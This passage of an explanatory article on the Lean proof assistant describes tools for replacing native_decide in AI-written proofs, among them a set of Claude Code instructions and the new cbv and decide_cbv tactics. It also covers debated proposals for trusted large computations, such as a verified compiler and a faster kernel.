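Someone has to work out which of these methods fits. GasStationManager's ReplaceNativeDecide, published in December 2025, gives this job to an AI model. It is a set of instructions for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The instructions define a helper that tries to replace one use of native_decide in a file with an explicit proof. A user can have Claude call the helper repeatedly until no uses are left. GasStationManager asked other Lean users for recipes that work with commonly used parts of Mathlib, to include in the instructions.

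If other attempts fail, the instructions tell the model to "trace the computation", which means working through the program's steps itself and proving each one in Lean. To prove that the first digit of 7,654,321 is 7, the model would prove that it equals the first digit of 765,432, and so on down to 7. This can succeed where decide gets stuck, because Lean supplies a theorem for each step of the function, so the model doesn't have to deal with the termination proof. GasStationManager wondered whether the compiler could supply the trace instead, perhaps as the C code it generates.

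In the trials on Aristotle's olympiad proofs and a few of Kimina's, every attempt eventually succeeded, "though some took longer than others", but GasStationManager didn't publish the success rate for first attempts, the time taken or the cost. The sample is small, and most of it is easy facts. The exponent of 2 in 8, for instance, follows from a general lemma about powers of primes, because 8 is 2³. GasStationManager asked for other collections of proofs to test, but nobody in the discussion offered one.

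Still, the kernel checks every replacement, so the tool can waste time but can't introduce an error that the original proof didn't have. It is practical for cleaning up a finished proof but would be less so inside a training loop, where a second model might have to repair thousands of proofs each round and the reward would partly measure that model's work.

### Evaluation by rewriting: cbv and decide_cbv

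In the same discussion, Kim Morrison said the real solution was to keep asking the owners of AI provers for a setting that leaves native_decide off by default. Morrison also hoped for new automation in 2026 that would handle small base cases with efficient, kernel-checked proofs, so that people could "wean the AIs off native_decide".

Less than two months later, on 16 February, Różowski (2026) announced a tactic of this kind, cbv, in *Experimental `cbv`and `cbv_decide` tactic in nightly*, and said that a version for decidable statements, decide_cbv, was in progress. Both came out in Lean 4.29 in March, and according to the 4.30 release notes in May, cbv is no longer experimental. Neither tactic adds an axiom or requires trust in the compiler.

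The name stands for "call by value", the usual strategy in programming languages of evaluating a function's inputs before the function itself. Lean's *Cbv Evaluator* documentation describes how the tactic imitates this by rewriting. Applied to fstdig 7654321, it would go roughly as follows:

1. The tactic rewrites the expression with a theorem that Lean has already proved about fstdig, namely that it equals "if n < 10 then n, else fstdig (n / 10)".
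2. It evaluates the condition first. Since 7,654,321 is not below 10, the tactic keeps only the second branch and does no work on the first.
3. It evaluates 7654321 / 10 to 765432 and starts again with the smaller number.
4. When it reaches 7, it combines the theorems from all the steps into one proof and passes that to the kernel.

For a statement p, decide_cbv evaluates decide p in this way. If the result is true, the tactic finishes the proof. If the result is false, it reports that p is false. If the evaluation gets stuck, it shows where.

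Reduction fails on several of Różowski's examples. Plain decide couldn't prove that 15 is not a power of a prime, but decide_cbv proved this and the same fact about 111,111,111,111,111,155. The larger number is easier than its size suggests because it ends in 5, so a search for its smallest factor would stop almost at once. The tactic also proved that 100,999 is a prime power, which requires more searching because the number is prime.

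Another example defines the Fibonacci numbers with two recursive calls and proves that the 200th is divisible by 3. Here rfl fails and cbv succeeds. A compiled program that followed the definition literally would make more than 10⁴¹ calls, so native_decide wouldn't finish either. cbv shares repeated parts of an expression, which probably lets it avoid repeating work.

Lean's developers have added benchmarks for the new tactics but haven't published times with the releases. The Lean Language Reference's release notes, *Lean 4.29.0 (2026-03-27)* (2026), mention tests based on a course in compiler verification, a sieve for finding primes, removing duplicates from a list, and a recursive function applied to numbers of up to 60 digits. Without times, it is hard to say how much slower cbv is than native_decide.

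The documentation calls cbv a "best-effort" tactic. It can't rewrite a function's input when the type of the function's result depends on that input, and it doesn't evaluate anything inside a function body or a "for all" until the variable has a value. By default, it also stops after 100,000 steps. The squares theorem in its original form has 10,000 cases, each with a multiplication, a division and at least one comparison, so it could well reach that limit. Users can raise the limit, but the proof grows with the number of steps, and the kernel must check all of it. For a few functions, library authors can register a theorem that lets cbv reach the answer in fewer steps.

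The design of cbv matches what Morrison hoped for. Whether it will reduce AI provers' use of native_decide is still unknown, because neither the announcement nor the release notes report tests on AI-written proofs. Aristotle's native_decide calls would be a good test, since they mostly involve well-founded recursion on small numbers. Lean's developers have also been removing native_decide from their own code. In version 4.30, they removed it from Lean's new library for web requests, and the same change added proofs that let them eliminate a possible runtime failure.

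### Proposals for larger computations

Rewriting one step at a time won't help with computations that need billions of steps. Lean users have suggested four ways to handle these, and each has met objections.

The most ambitious option is to prove the compiler correct. Voss, in the discussion he started, estimated that this might cost tens of millions of dollars in labour and be harder than verifying CompCert, a C compiler verified in Rocq. GasStationManager thought AI systems might soon do much of the work. Carneiro said this level of trust in compiled programs is "not in lean's future".

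Rocq offers a partial model for the separate evaluator that Böving prefers. Its vm_compute command evaluates terms on a virtual machine, but this adds a good deal of code that users must trust. Chris Bailey, who wrote the Nanoda checker, doubts that Lean can copy it. Reduction in Lean repeatedly involves working out the types of expressions and checking whether two terms are equal, so a fast machine would constantly have to translate its results back into ordinary terms. When he worked on adapting a well-known abstract machine to Lean's kernel, he found that these translations cancelled any advantage. His objection applies to an evaluator that has to follow the kernel's rules closely. An engine that only runs finished programs could avoid the problem, but its developers would have to show that it agrees with the kernel.

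A restricted native_decide would need less new code. Jason Rute wanted a version without known exploits, so that a false theorem would require a real compiler bug. Carneiro thought a tactic limited to pure computation, with no unproved replacements, would be very useful for heavy calculations. Such a tactic would have excluded the `Array.foldl` contradiction but not the UInt64 error, which came from the compiler itself. It would suit projects that already accept compiled evaluation, but not Mathlib, because independent checkers still couldn't repeat the calculation.

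The remaining proposal is to make the kernel faster. Carneiro said the kernel is "not really optimized at all", and some evidence suggests that checkers can do better. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "perf/church-numerals"* page reports times for a calculation that takes 14,520 steps of substituting an argument into a function. One checker finished in 2 milliseconds and another took 81. The test measures little besides substitution, so it doesn't predict how either would handle arrays or hash tables.

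Rute called changes to the kernel "scary and dangerous", and fast arithmetic has already introduced soundness bugs there. He suggested proving each improvement correct in Lean4Lean before adopting it. Carneiro also raised the possibility of giving the kernel a special rule for well-founded recursion that applies only to expressions without free variables and doesn't inspect the termination proof. Breitner worried that ignoring the proof could leave the kernel reducing forever. With a safe rule, `decide +kernel` could handle many of the small calculations for which provers now use native_decide. The largest certificates would still be out of reach, because they would need an improvement of several thousandfold, far more than even fortyfold.
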